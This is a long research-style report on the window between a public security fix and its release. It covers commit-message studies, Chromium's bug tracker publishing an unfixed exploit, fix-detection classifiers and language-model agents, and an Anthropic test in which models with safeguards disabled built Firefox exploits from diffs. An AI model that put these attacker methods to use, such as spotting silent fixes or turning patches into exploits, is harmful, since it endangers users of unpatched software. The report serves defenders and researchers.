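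The larger group of 20,951 is a better guide. Three quarters of them had a gap of 150 days or less, but a minority with very long gaps raised the average to 219 days. Even these figures overstate how long a fix goes unannounced, because the gap starts at the earliest public trace, which may be a bug report from long before the fix, and ends at the NVD date, which can be later than the project's own advisory.

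The study understates the problem in another respect, because it includes only vulnerabilities that eventually got a CVE number and so misses fixes that were never announced. Any study that starts from a vulnerability database has this gap, and counting the missing fixes would require another way to identify them.

### How little the commit messages reveal

Even when a fix does get an advisory, its commit message often contains few clues. *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (Islam and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 50,673 messages from commits linked from vulnerability databases, dated June 1999 to October 2025. It graded each message by the kinds of security dictionary terms that a program found in it.

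| Grade | What the message contains | GitHub | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Everything below, plus severity and type of weakness | 0% | 0% |
| Very good | An identifier such as a CVE number, a security term, a flaw and an action | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Good | A security term, a flaw and an action such as "fix" | 8.2% | 35.8% |
| Medium | An action, with either a flaw or a security term | 31.0% | 41.7% |
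| Poor | At least one term from the dictionary | 43.1% | 19.9% |
| Very poor | None | 15.6% | 1.9% |

Nearly 59% of the GitHub messages were poor or very poor. The message on the invented libpicto fix, "Check row length before copying", would probably be among them.

Linux messages did better, with 39% graded good and under 1% very poor. A message can be graded good for describing a bug carefully, even if it doesn't warn that an attacker could use it, so a project that makes no announcements can still do well. Fewer than 1% were very good. That grade requires an identifier, and kernel fixes normally get their CVE numbers only after developers have written the message.

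The study repeats work that Reis and colleagues published in 2023 and found much the same result for the same period on GitHub. Islam and Zacchiroli also conclude that messages are getting worse, since the share graded good fell from 11.4% in the original study to 8.2% in theirs, which covers a longer period. About half of that drop comes from differences between the two studies, because their own figure for the original period was 9.9%. But subtracting their counts for the original period from their counts for the longer one leaves 9,940 GitHub messages written after August 2022. Of these, 5.8% were good and 17.8% were very poor, up from 14.1% very poor in the original period.

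## How do unfixed flaws become readable in public bug trackers?

A bug tracker entry often explains a flaw in full, even when the corresponding commit message reveals little. Chromium encourages researchers to send steps that reproduce the flaw, an analysis, a proof of concept and a suggested patch. All of this would also help an attacker, so projects normally hide such entries. Some still become readable before the flaw is fixed, either because somebody makes a mistake or because the project's rules allow it.

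### A Chromium report that opened too early

In December 2022, Lyra Rebane, an independent security researcher, privately reported a flaw in Background Fetch, a Chromium feature that lets a website finish a large download after the user has left the page. The flaw let a malicious site keep code running in a visitor's browser. In recent versions of Edge, the code ran unseen even after the visitor closed the browser. CSO Online's *Google leaks details for Chromium bug that can turn browsers into bots* (2026) says the possible harm is limited but serious, and that it includes tracking people and using thousands of browsers to flood another website with traffic. The code stayed inside the browser's sandbox, so it could not read the user's files.

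Chromium's developers fixed part of the problem in January 2023 by changing how these downloads appeared on screen. Stopping the code from running indefinitely needed a deeper change, including a new time limit in the feature's specification. In October 2024, a Google developer noted that the flaw was still open and asked for progress, according to ThreatCluster's *Google Exposes Unfixed Chromium Flaw Allowing Remote Code Execution* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site BleepingComputer.

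A year later Google nearly removed Background Fetch. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025), a proposal on a public mailing list, said that fewer than 0.00002% of page loads used the feature, too few to justify maintaining it and dealing with its security issues. It did not say what those issues were, or whether Rebane's flaw was one of them. Developers objected that some sites had no other way to run long downloads, and Google withdrew the plan after six days. One objector, a podcaster whose site used the feature, would have understood removing it for a security reason, but thought low use alone was a poor reason. Rebane's report was almost three years old by then, but people outside the project could not read it.

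On 10 February 2026 someone marked the flaw as fixed, then reopened it a few minutes later when concerns came up. HackingPassion's *Google Leaked the Chrome Bug That Turns Your Browser Into a Botnet* says Google's staff then changed the entry's labels so it could go through the company's reward programme, and marked it as fixed again on 12 February. Rebane received $1,000, although no complete fix had shipped. Under Chromium's procedure, marking a report as fixed puts it in the queue for the panel that decides on rewards, so somebody may have set the wrong status to get Rebane paid. That status also starts a 14-week countdown to publication.

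The countdown ended on 20 May, and Chromium's automation made the entry public, including the proof of concept. Rebane tried the code on Edge 148 and a test version of Chrome 150 and publicly reported that it still worked. Google had hidden the entry again by 22 May, but people had already archived it, and CSO Online reported that a copy was easy to find.

Press accounts disagree on several details. HackingPassion gives the issue number as 40062121, while devtake's *Google's bug tracker auto-published exploit code for an unpatched Chromium flaw* gives it as 1396278. Both are probably right, because Chromium moved to a new tracker in 2024 and renumbered old issues. Both accounts list the flaw as priority 1 and severity 2, which is medium on a scale where 3 is low. Android Authority gives the severity as 1, perhaps confusing it with the priority, and ThreatCluster calls the flaw critical. The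 report was 41 months old when it became public, but Android Authority says 29 months and HotHardware's *Millions of Chrome and Edge Users Exposed To Alarming Exploit* says 46.

A fix seems to have shipped in Chrome 149 on 2 June, 13 days after the entry opened, but the evidence is fairly thin. HackingPassion, a personal blog that lists Google's release notes for businesses among its sources, says that version 149 blocks the behaviour the exploit relied on, and Google's *Chrome 149* (2026) confirms the release date. Devtake wrote in late May that Chrome 149 contained no fix, but it dated that release to 13 May, so it was probably describing an earlier version. Other Chromium-based browsers remained exposed until they adopted version 149.

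### What went wrong with the 14-week timer

The *Chrome Security FAQ* explains why Chromium waits 14 weeks to open an entry. The project wants to open it once most Chrome users have the fix, but other products contain the same code and need time to ship their own updates. The maker of the invented photo app took 87 days to ship libpicto's fix, so it would have finished 11 days before such a deadline.

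According to the FAQ, the 14 weeks start when the fix enters Chromium's code, but the automation starts the timer when someone marks the entry as fixed. The two dates are normally about the same. In Rebane's case, according to devtake, the timer started even though no fix had entered the code when the entry was marked as fixed. Chromium's *Bug Life Cycle and Reporting Guidelines* lists a separate status, "Verified", for a fix that someone has tested and confirmed, but the timer doesn't require it.

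Chromium asks developers to put the bug's number in the description of each fix, so the automation could check that a commit mentions the bug before opening its entry. That might not have helped here, because the partial fix from January 2023 could have passed the check. Running the proof of concept on the current version of Chrome would be more reliable, but it would take more work, and some reports don't include one that can run automatically. Devtake says this was the second time in 2026 that the timer had exposed a serious flaw, but doesn't identify the first.

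### Reports that open by design

Chromium also opens some reports of unfixed flaws on purpose. If a flaw has low severity and nobody is actively investigating it, the report may become public after about four weeks. The project hopes someone with the right knowledge will then find and fix the flaw. An earlier copy of Chromium's FAQ mentions only that other project contributors may see such reports, so the four-week rule is probably fairly recent.

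The rule works only if the security team grades the flaw correctly soon after the report arrives. Rebane's flaw was one grade above low. If the team had graded it low under today's rule, its details could have become public within weeks, even if no one had made a mistake about its status.

Other entries may be public from the start because the Chromium project doesn't treat them as security reports. It counts a fault as a security issue only if it affects a version of Chrome that Google ships. A fault that is harmless in Chrome may be dangerous in a product that another company builds from Chromium's code with different settings. The project warns that attackers can search public entries and commits for such faults, and says that the makers of other products are responsible for understanding the code they ship.

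Automated testing adds many more reports. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects, and by May 2025 it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects. It reports each flaw privately, then makes the report public after 90 days or when a fix is released, whichever comes first. Maintainers can get up to 14 more days if they have scheduled a release. If a project has nobody left to write fixes, the report still becomes public at the deadline, and anyone can download the input that causes the crash.

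Syzbot, Google's fuzzing service for the Linux kernel, has no such deadline. It posts its reports to public mailing lists and a public website, often with a small program that reproduces the crash. This fits the kernel developers' view that security bugs are ordinary bugs. Another argument for publishing the reports is that the fuzzer behind syzbot is open source, so an attacker can run it too.

Most crashes are of little use to an attacker, but it can be hard to tell which ones matter. In *SyzScope* (2022), Zou and colleagues re-examined more than a thousand syzbot bugs that had looked low-risk and found that 183 of them, more than 15%, could have serious effects, such as letting an attacker write to memory of their choice. Some of the 183 had no fix yet. The study concerns the kernel, so its figure can't be applied to Chromium's low-severity reports.

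People also file security flaws in public by accident. Anyone can read a new issue in a public GitHub repository, and maintainers have to switch on GitHub's private reporting form before a researcher can use it. Some reporters don't know where to send a private report, and others don't realise they have found a vulnerability. Chromium reduces this risk by taking security reports through a separate form that restricts who can see them from the start.

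| Type of report | When outsiders can read it | Can they read it before a fix exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, medium severity or above | 14 weeks after someone marks it as fixed | Only by mistake |
| Chromium, low severity | After about four weeks, if nobody is investigating | Yes |
| OSS-Fuzz | When a fix is released, or after 90 days | Yes, if the deadline passes first |
| Syzbot | When syzbot sends it to a public list | Yes |
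| Ordinary GitHub issue | Immediately | Yes |

Even a hidden bug tracker entry can hint at a flaw, because a commit that links to an entry the public can't open may well be a security fix.

### Half-day and 0.75-day vulnerabilities

In 2023 the security company Aqua Security proposed names for two stages between a zero-day and an ordinary n-day. It calls a flaw a "half-day" when the maintainers know of it and details are public, for instance on GitHub, but no official release fixes it. The flaw becomes a "0.75-day" when a fixed release exists but the flaw has no CVE number, or its database entry doesn't yet identify the affected product. Scanners that compare a company's installed software with vulnerability databases can't warn about a flaw that the databases don't properly list.

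The libpicto flaw was a half-day from 20 March, when the fix became public, until version 4.2 came out on 3 April. The flaw was then a 0.75-day until the advisory of 7 April. Rebane's flaw was a half-day for 13 days, and the cohttp flaw was also a half-day when its maintainer posted the proposed fix for review.

Aqua's best-known example of a half-day is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which many Java programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record specially written text. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation on 24 November 2021. By 30 November, Log4j's developers were discussing a fix in public on GitHub. The fix's title described a restriction on how Log4j looks up information on other servers, and did not call it a security fix. Working exploit code appeared online on 9 December, and the fixed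 version, 2.15.0, reached users on 10 December together with the CVE entry.

The flaw was therefore a half-day for about ten days, and hardly a 0.75-day at all. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, later found attempts to exploit it from 1 December, the day after the public discussion began, but saw no mass exploitation until after the disclosure. Whoever made the first attempts may have read the proposed fix, but could also have learned of the flaw in another way. Chen's report was a week old by then, and other people may have found the same flaw.

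The period can be much longer than 0.75 days. With the Zephyr flaw, a company relying on a scanner would have had no warning between the first release that included the fix and the database entry, which appeared more than a year after the commit.

### Is it worth opening old reports?

Once a fix has reached most users, there are strong reasons to make the bug report public. Other developers can learn how the mistake happened and look for it in their own code. Researchers can check whether the fix was complete and study how projects handle security. Sridharkumar and colleagues, for example, needed public discussions to work out why disclosures were late. Keeping reports secret permanently would also make it easier for a company to leave a flaw unfixed for years without outsiders noticing.

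The Chromium project gives some groups access to security bug reports before making them public. These are companies that build products on its code, operating system distributors that include it, and people who contribute significantly to fixing security bugs. The project does not give this access to makers of antivirus software and similar products. Early access helps larger companies prepare their updates, but a small team that doesn't know about it has to wait until the report is public.

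Opening a report is harder to justify when no fix exists. In Rebane's case, the flaw had been open for 41 months, and a fix apparently shipped 13 days after the public could read about it. During those 13 days, working exploit code was in circulation and users had no update to install. The timing seems to support the usual argument for opening such reports, which is that publicity makes developers act. But developers may already have been working on the fix, and one case can't settle the matter.

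A deadline such as OSS-Fuzz's can put pressure on developers before the report opens, because they know the date in advance. In Rebane's case the date created no such pressure, because the tracker already listed the flaw as fixed. If Google had known that an unfixed flaw would become public on 20 May, it could have tried to finish the repair by then or extended the restriction. Chromium's four-week rule gives some warning, but it applies to flaws that nobody is working on, so it may not put pressure on anyone. The rule's main benefit is the chance that an outsider will help.

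Google could create some of that pressure without publishing the details. It could post a brief notice, like Project Zero's early announcements, when a Chromium entry stays open for more than a year. In Rebane's case, this would have revealed the delay as early as December 2023. Attackers would also have learned which product contained an old, unfixed flaw, but finding it would still have taken them some work.

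### Why hiding an entry again doesn't remove the copies

When Google hid Rebane's report again, it restricted access only on its own tracker and could not control copies saved elsewhere. A web archive continues to show its copy of a page after the original site blocks access, and anyone who has downloaded the proof of concept can share it.

Other systems distribute copies automatically. GitHub can email the text of a new issue to everyone watching the repository, and deleting the issue doesn't delete those emails. A mailing list sends each message to all its subscribers, and the Linux kernel's list archive lets anyone download its contents and run a mirror, so syzbot's reports soon exist in many places. A Git repository is also easy to copy with its whole history, and removing a commit from the original doesn't remove it from existing copies.

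Hiding an entry again still has some value, because people who look for it later won't find it in the tracker, and a careless attacker may then give up. The benefit is smaller when the mistake has attracted news coverage. On 25 May 2026, eight days before Chrome users received the fix, a crawler would have found Rebane's report locked in Chromium's tracker, but it could still have collected an archived copy and news articles explaining how the flaw worked.

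## How reliably can a security fix be told apart from an ordinary commit?

An attacker needs only one unreleased security fix, and can find one in a busy repository with very little work. Finding nearly all of them without also flagging hundreds of harmless commits is much harder, but a developer who wants to keep such fixes out of a training set has to find most of them.

### Clues outside the code

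In *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, Barth, Li and colleagues (2011) used Firefox 3 to measure how much attackers could gain from commits that link to private tracker entries. Developers made 14,541 commits to the browser's main repository in the year or so before Firefox 3.5 replaced it. Of these, 125 fixed vulnerabilities, according to the list Mozilla published afterwards.

Commit messages regularly included the bug number. The researchers simulated an attacker who looked up each number in Mozilla's tracker and checked whether the entry was private or had been private before. On 260 of 300 days, this attacker would have known of at least one fix that users had not yet received, without reading any code. One fix could account for several of those days because it stayed useful to the attacker until the next security update, and updates came about a month apart.

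Contributors to Metasploit, a toolkit for breaking into computers, had already used commit messages to find security fixes, and Mozilla responded by obscuring its messages. Barth and colleagues tested what attackers could still learn if the messages revealed nothing. They gave a standard classifier only the author of each commit, the directory and type of the files it changed, the size of the change, and the time and day. For each simulated day, they trained it on commits made before the latest security update, using only what Mozilla had disclosed by then. The classifier then ranked the newer commits by how likely they were to fix a vulnerability.

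If an attacker finds a fix ten days before the update that delivers it, users are exposed for ten extra days. The table gives the total extra exposure for an attacker who examines one or two commits a day. The Firefox 3 figures cover 229 days and exclude the first 50, when the classifier had too few examples to learn from. The Firefox 3.5 figures cover about five and a half months.

| Commits examined per day | Firefox 3, ranked by classifier | Firefox 3, random order | Firefox 3.5, ranked by classifier | Firefox 3.5, random order |
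|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 extra days | 47 | 97 | 25 |
| 2 | 148 extra days | 82 | 113 | 44 |

In Firefox 3, the commit that the classifier ranked first was a security fix on 34% of days. Attackers who could examine seven or more commits a day did about as well by picking at random. These figures assume that the attacker recognises a fix on reading it. An attacker who overlooked one fix a day would have to examine 12 commits a day instead of two to gain about as much.

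None of the clues revealed much on its own. The most useful was the commit's author: only 38 of 516 authors had written a security fix, and the four with the highest proportion of security fixes all belonged to Mozilla's security group. Yet the attacker would have lost only about 8 days on average if authors' names had been hidden, and Mozilla's agreement with its contributors did not allow that. Barth and colleagues concluded that obscuring more clues would bring diminishing returns, since an attacker picking commits at random still did fairly well. They therefore wanted fixes kept private until release. Mozilla now relies on faster releases instead.

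The same classifier would make a poor filter. It gave many commits a score of about 1% whether or not they fixed a vulnerability, and no cut-off separated fixes from other commits. It helped the attacker only because it often put at least one fix near the top of the list.

### Linux commits with no public discussion

Linux developers are supposed to post every change to a public mailing list before a maintainer accepts it, but they may discuss fixes for serious vulnerabilities in private. Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues realised in *The Sound of Silence* (2020) that a commit with no earlier public discussion may therefore be one of these fixes.

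Researchers subscribed to all 200 or so of the Linux kernel's public mailing lists and collected 516,197 messages between May and December 2019. A program compared the changes posted there with 30,396 commits from the same period, allowing for the edits that maintainers often make. It matched about 96% of the commits, leaving 1,240 without a match. The researchers could discard 112 of these automatically because each either undid an earlier commit or came from Linus Torvalds, who sometimes skips the lists.

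That left 1,128 commits to check by hand. Many were minor style corrections, and several maintainers said they had forgotten to post their changes. But 29 of the commits fixed a total of 12 vulnerabilities, as the commits' authors confirmed. Security fixes made up about 0.1% of all commits and 2.6% of those the researchers checked by hand. An attacker using this method would read about 38 other commits for each security fix. That comes to about six commits a day, or ten minutes' reading, compared with more than three hours a day to read every commit.

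The researchers also measured how long two Linux distributions, Debian 10 and Ubuntu 18.04, took to apply each of the 12 fixes. For most of the vulnerabilities, an attacker would have had a lead of 2 to 179 days. But Ubuntu had applied three of the fixes, and Debian one, before they became public.

Nobody knows how many fixes the method missed. It can't find fixes that developers discussed in public, and there are no statistics on how common those are. They may be more common now that the kernel project treats bugs found with AI as public. The commit author would have been a useful clue here too, because three of the 12 fixes came from Jann Horn of Google Project Zero.

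### Detectors that read the code

A crawler that copies only a repository does not collect the bug tracker or mailing lists, so a detector may have to work from the commit alone. Researchers usually judge these detectors by precision, the share of flagged commits that are security fixes, and recall, the share of all security fixes that are flagged. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

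VulFixMiner, which Zhou, Pacheco and colleagues introduced in *Finding A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), does not use the commit message, because the message of a silent fix should reveal nothing. It passes the lines removed and added in each file to CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code and its documentation, which turns each file's changes into a list of numbers. VulFixMiner averages these lists across files and uses the average to calculate a score for the whole commit.

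The detector was trained on 204 Java and Python projects and tested on 52 others. The test was unusually realistic because it kept ordinary commits in their natural proportion, with 495 fixes among 143,989 commits, or 0.34%. It was still a little easier than real use because the dataset excluded very large commits and projects with only one known fix. The data was also split by project rather than by date, so the detector could learn from fixes made later than those in the test.

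VulFixMiner ranked a randomly chosen fix above a randomly chosen ordinary commit 81% of the time on Java projects and 73% of the time on Python projects (a measure called AUC). Guessing would give 50%. Someone who read the code in VulFixMiner's ranking order would find 49% of the fixes after reading 5% of the changed lines.

AUC can make a detector look better than it is when fixes are rare. At an AUC of 81%, a fix ranks below 19% of ordinary commits on average, or about 16,700 commits in the Java test. *Fixseeker* (2025), which introduces another detector of silent fixes, therefore also uses a measure based on precision and recall that doesn't count the many ordinary commits a detector correctly ignores.

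*HERMES* (Nguyen-Truong, Kang and colleagues, 2022) uses text from bug trackers as well as the commit's message and code. In one example, the commit message is only "Fix #486", but the title of the linked report contains the word "vulnerability". The detector has separate classifiers for the message, the code and the linked report, and a fourth that combines their results. Because 63% of commits had no linked report, a program matched each of these to the most similar report, even if it came from another project. On commits with known links, the program picked the right report 55% of the time.

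HERMES, which uses bug reports as well as commit messages and code, was tested on 1,132 fixes and 5,995 ordinary commits from 205 Java projects. In each of ten rounds, it was trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the rest. Its precision was 74%, recall 66% and F1 70%. An older detector that used only the message and code had a precision of 52% and a recall of 81%, so the bug reports reduced false alarms, but HERMES also missed more fixes. This test was much easier than VulFixMiner's because nearly one commit in six was a fix, the same projects could appear in both training and testing, and the commits were not split by date. Some bug reports may also contain comments added after the vulnerability became known.

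### Fixes that nobody disclosed

Most detectors learn from fixes linked to a CVE entry. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Identification on Data in the Wild* (Irsan, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) checked whether such detectors also recognise fixes that nobody reported. Its main test used 784 fixes that security analysts had verified by hand, all from Java projects on GitHub.

Detectors scored much lower on undisclosed fixes than on disclosed ones. The F1 score of a CodeBERT version that read only the code fell from 91% to 9%, because its recall fell from 85% to 5%. When it could also read the commit messages, its F1 score fell from 93% to 20%. GRAPE, a detector that represents a code change as a graph, fell from 79% to 44%. Training CodeBERT on a much larger dataset covering many programming languages helped, but its score still fell from 71% to 44%. These tests had only one or five ordinary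 commits for each fix, so the scores would be even lower at a realistic ratio.

One reason for the fall is that disclosed fixes often reveal that they are security fixes. In the larger collection, 15% of the commit messages included the CVE number. A simple program could tell disclosed from undisclosed fixes with 84% accuracy by the wording of their messages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) also found that models rely mainly on the message, and that training on messages alone worked nearly as well as training on whole commits. This reliance makes it harder for models to find fixes like libpicto's, whose message revealed little.

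The undisclosed and disclosed fixes also address different kinds of flaw. Irsan and colleagues classified 50 of the undisclosed fixes by hand and found mostly mishandled errors and resources, whereas the disclosed fixes more often concerned malicious input to web pages. Some of this difference may depend on what counts as a vulnerability. For example, they counted a deadlock that could freeze the database Apache Doris, but its developers treated the deadlock as an ordinary bug.

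The test set probably also lacks the hardest cases. Its creators searched commit messages for security-related words and checked only the matches by hand, so they would have missed any fix whose message contained none of those words.

Irsan and colleagues had more success when they added undisclosed fixes to the training data. They trained CodeBERT on earlier commits and tested it on later ones, as someone using it in practice would have to. Its F1 score on undisclosed fixes rose from 56% to 78%, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 82%. But the test set was small and had equal numbers of fixes and ordinary commits. The percentages correspond to 62 of 76 fixes caught, with 21 false alarms.

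The researchers also say that adding just 100 undisclosed fixes clearly improved the score, from 44% to 51%. This comparison seems to mix two test sets. On the later commits, CodeBERT had already scored 56% without any undisclosed fixes, so the first 100 may not have helped at all.

### Language models and agents

Irsan and colleagues also asked seven language models with no special training to identify which commits were security fixes. The best, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 score of 54%, compared with 49% for random guessing. GPT-4.1 identified 6% of the fixes and o3-mini identified 3%.

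The wording of the question probably explains much of this. The model received the commit message and the diff, and was asked whether it had detected a security vulnerability, not whether the commit fixed one. A model that analyzed a fix correctly could reasonably answer "no", since the new code is safe.

They also checked whether a model was better at recognising security fixes among commits it might have seen in training. The small Llama 3.1 model they tested scored 45% on commits from before its knowledge cutoff and 47% on later ones, which was not a significant difference.

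Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to Agents*, addressed the better question of whether a commit fixes a vulnerability. They tested six models on PatchDB, a collection of about 12,000 fixes and 23,000 other commits, and compared three ways of using them. The first gave the model only the diff. The second added the commit message and other details, including any CVE number, which largely reveals the answer. The third used the model as an agent that could obtain an analysis of the diff or more information about the commit before answering.

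The agents raised the fewest false alarms, wrongly flagging an average of 14% of ordinary commits, compared with 23% for models that saw only the diff. The agent using GPT-4o had a precision of 86% but an F1 score of 56%, so it caught only about 41% of the fixes. PatchFinder, an older kind of detector, had an F1 score of 84% but flagged 46% of ordinary commits.

The precision figures also seem inconsistent with the data set. About a third of PatchDB's commits are fixes, but the agent's precision, recall and false-alarm rate can all be correct only if fixes made up well over half of the test commits. At PatchDB's ratio, the agent's precision would be about 59%. The newest model in either study is GPT-5, from August 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

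The best evidence from real use comes from Vulnerability Spoiler Alert, a language-model monitor that follows ten open-source projects. *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert* describes its first three months. A small model screens new commits and passes suspicious ones to a larger model, then to an agent. The task is to judge whether a commit fixes a vulnerability, which the monitor's creator considers far easier than judging whether code is vulnerable.

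The monitor produced 152 findings. Of these, 47 matched vulnerabilities with CVE numbers and an automatic check supported another 64, leaving 41 false alarms. Its precision was 73% if the automatic checks were right, or 31% counting only the CVEs. The monitor's creator reports on the blog Spaceraccoon that it caught 35 of the vulnerabilities an average of two days before their CVE entries appeared. The longest lead was 27 days, for a flaw in the web framework Next.js, according to a summary of *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert*.

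This precision is higher than most laboratory tests would suggest, and it was measured on live commits. But it comes from one person's report on ten projects, the monitor ran only intermittently because of the cost, and the figures don't include the number of fixes it missed.

### Why rare fixes produce so many false alarms

Firefox 3 received an average of 38.6 commits a day, of which 0.34 (0.88%) fixed vulnerabilities. At that rate, 10,000 commits would contain 88 fixes. A detector with 90% recall that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary commits would catch 79 of the fixes and raise 496 false alarms, giving it a precision of about 14%. If fixes and ordinary commits were equally common, its precision would be 95%.

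The table repeats the calculation with figures from the studies. Precision depends on how common fixes are, but recall and the false-alarm rate should stay roughly the same if the commits are similar. Several of the rates follow from other figures reported in the studies.

| Detector | Share of fixes in its test | Precision in its test | Recall | False-alarm rate | Fixes caught out of 88 | False alarms | Precision at Firefox 3's rate |
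|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for security words in messages (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.13% | 1.3% | 38% | 3.8% | 34 | 374 | 8% |
| HERMES | 16% | 74% | 66% | 4.4% | 58 | 434 | 12% |
| CodeBERT trained on disclosed fixes, tested on undisclosed ones (Irsan and colleagues) | 17% | 77% | 11% | 0.7% | 10 | 65 | 13% |
| CodeBERT trained on both, tested on later undisclosed fixes (Irsan and colleagues) | 50% | 75% | 82% | 28% | 72 | 2,739 | 2.6% |
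| GPT-4o agent (Han and colleagues) | Over 50% | 86% | 41% | 14% | 36 | 1,427 | 2.5% |

Four of these detectors had a precision of at least 74% in their own tests, but none would reach 15% if security fixes made up the same share of commits as in Firefox 3. The two that would be most precise at that share may not be the most useful, since one of them misses almost nine in ten security fixes.

VulFixMiner is not in the table because Zhou and colleagues didn't report its recall at a fixed cut-off. At its usual setting, it flagged 577 commits that they had labelled as ordinary, a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, which would mean 40 false alarms in 10,000 commits. Its recall at this setting was probably well below the 49% it reached with 5% of the lines, because it flagged fewer than 1% of commits. If it caught a quarter of the fixes, it would find 22 of the 88, with a precision of about 35%.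 This may be the best that any of these detectors would do under realistic conditions.

If security fixes were as rare as in Firefox 3, a detector that caught 90% of them could wrongly flag only about 0.3% of ordinary commits and still match the 73% precision of Vulnerability Spoiler Alert. That monitor may keep its false-positive rate similarly low by checking each suspicious commit several times. It may also benefit from following projects where security fixes are more common than in Firefox 3.

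To keep experiments affordable, researchers often test detectors on data in which security fixes are more common than in real projects. *Code Change Intention, Development Artifact and History Vulnerability* (2025), for example, tests a language-model detector on 1,689 fixes and 26,468 ordinary commits. This ratio of about 1 to 16 makes the test harder than most, but fixes are still nearly seven times as common as in Firefox 3.

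Measured performance depends on which ordinary commits are used in a test, as well as how many. *Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026) tested programs that match commits to vulnerabilities already disclosed, and found F1 scores up to 95% higher with randomly chosen commits than with realistic candidates. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) reports a similar problem with programs that predict which commits introduce vulnerabilities. These programs performed significantly worse when they had to classify every commit in a project.

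The harm from false alarms depends on who is using the detector. A security team that has to investigate 496 false alarms to find 79 fixes may soon give up. A developer filtering training data could discard all 575 flagged commits and lose about 5% of the ordinary commits. The nine fixes the detector missed may be a bigger problem for that developer.

### Fixes labelled as ordinary commits

All these scores depend on labels that are partly wrong. Researchers usually treat a commit as a security fix if a vulnerability database links to it, and as an ordinary commit otherwise. A fix for a vulnerability that nobody disclosed therefore counts as an ordinary commit.

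Zhou and colleagues checked how many of VulFixMiner's 577 apparent false alarms were real vulnerability fixes missing from the labels. They showed a random sample of 82 to six security experts, who judged that 29 (35%) did fix vulnerabilities. If the same share holds for all 577, about 200 were correct detections, and the test projects contained at least 40% more fixes than the 495 in the labels.

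Other evidence suggests that unlabelled fixes are common. Four of the 12 Linux vulnerabilities that Ramsauer and colleagues found had no CVE number. *Using AI to discover silently patch vulnerabilities in open source*, a 2025 BSidesSF talk, described using two language models to read projects' public lists of changes and having engineers check the results. According to the talk, this method found more than 600 vulnerabilities, most of them previously unreported.

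Security fixes mislabeled as ordinary commits can make a detector look worse than it is, because some of its apparent false alarms are real fixes. They also make fixes look rarer than they are. If Firefox 3 had twice as many fixes as Mozilla disclosed, the detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 24%, not 14%.

But the same labels can also make recall look too high, because a silent fix with no label isn't counted as a miss when the detector fails to flag it. Wrong labels also affect training, since the detector learns to treat some real fixes as harmless. Barth and colleagues had this problem when Mozilla disclosed a flaw some time after shipping its fix. They corrected the label after the disclosure and thought the effect on their classifier was slight, but if a flaw is never disclosed, its fix keeps the wrong label.

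Some labels wrongly mark ordinary changes as security fixes. Irsan and colleagues found that 12% of the commits in their largest collection of disclosed fixes were merges, which combine many earlier commits. One merge in the web application NocoDB changed several hundred files, and only a small part of it was the fix. When the researchers kept only fixes that changed a single file of code, the F1 score on undisclosed fixes rose from 56% to 58%. Linux's policy of giving CVE numbers to bug fixes in general also leads to ordinary changes being labeled as security fixes.

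Experts could correct old labels by reading more commits, but the newest commits are harder to label correctly. For more than a year after the Zephyr fix, anyone building a training set from the National Vulnerability Database would have labelled that fix as an ordinary commit.

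## How quickly can a published fix be turned into an attack?

An attacker who has found a security fix still has to work out how to trigger the flaw and build an exploit. This used to take specialists weeks, which gave users time to update first. Xiao and colleagues recall that the WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used, and that the public exploit for Citrix Bleed took about two weeks to appear in 2023. In 2020 the security company Mandiant looked at 25 n-days and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

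In tests during 2026, language models took hours to turn a published fix into an attack. The tests differed considerably in how much help the researchers gave the model and how much of a real attack it had to complete.

### Anthropic's test on 18 Firefox fixes

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of six of the company's models on 18 fixes for SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. Fifteen of the fixes had shipped in Firefox 148 on 24 February and three in Firefox 149 on 24 March. All 18 had been public for at least 90 days, so the test recreated a patch gap that had already closed.

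For each fix, the models received the diff, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and two working copies of the engine, one from before the fix and one with it. They could use a command line and a text editor but not the internet. The researchers withheld the advisory, the private tracker entry and the reporter's proof of concept, and removed the regression test from the diff. The models therefore lacked a clue that Exodus Intelligence had in 2019, when a public test came with the V8 fix. But the severity rating marked each change as a security fix, so the models didn't have to find it among ordinary commits.

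The first task was to write a proof of concept that crashed the old engine but not the new one. With three attempts per fix, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded for two of the 18 fixes, the newer Opus 4.8 for 11, and Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, for 14. Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes, 13 within 40 minutes, and the last in roughly three hours. These times are the fastest of three attempts for each fix. They also assume that an attacker works on all the fixes at once, since 13 jobs of at least 12 minutes each can't fit into 40 minutes one after another.

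The researchers then asked the models to turn their crashes into working exploits. An exploit counted only if it read a secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach and failed on the repaired engine. Mythos Preview produced eight, the first in just under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards of its public models for the test.

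Mozilla published the fix behind that first exploit 18 days before it released Firefox 148. An attacker who had Mythos Preview and started at once would have had a working exploit for nearly all of that time. Across all 18 fixes, the median time between publication and release was 19 days, so an attacker who needed 12 hours to build an exploit would usually still have had more than two weeks to use it.

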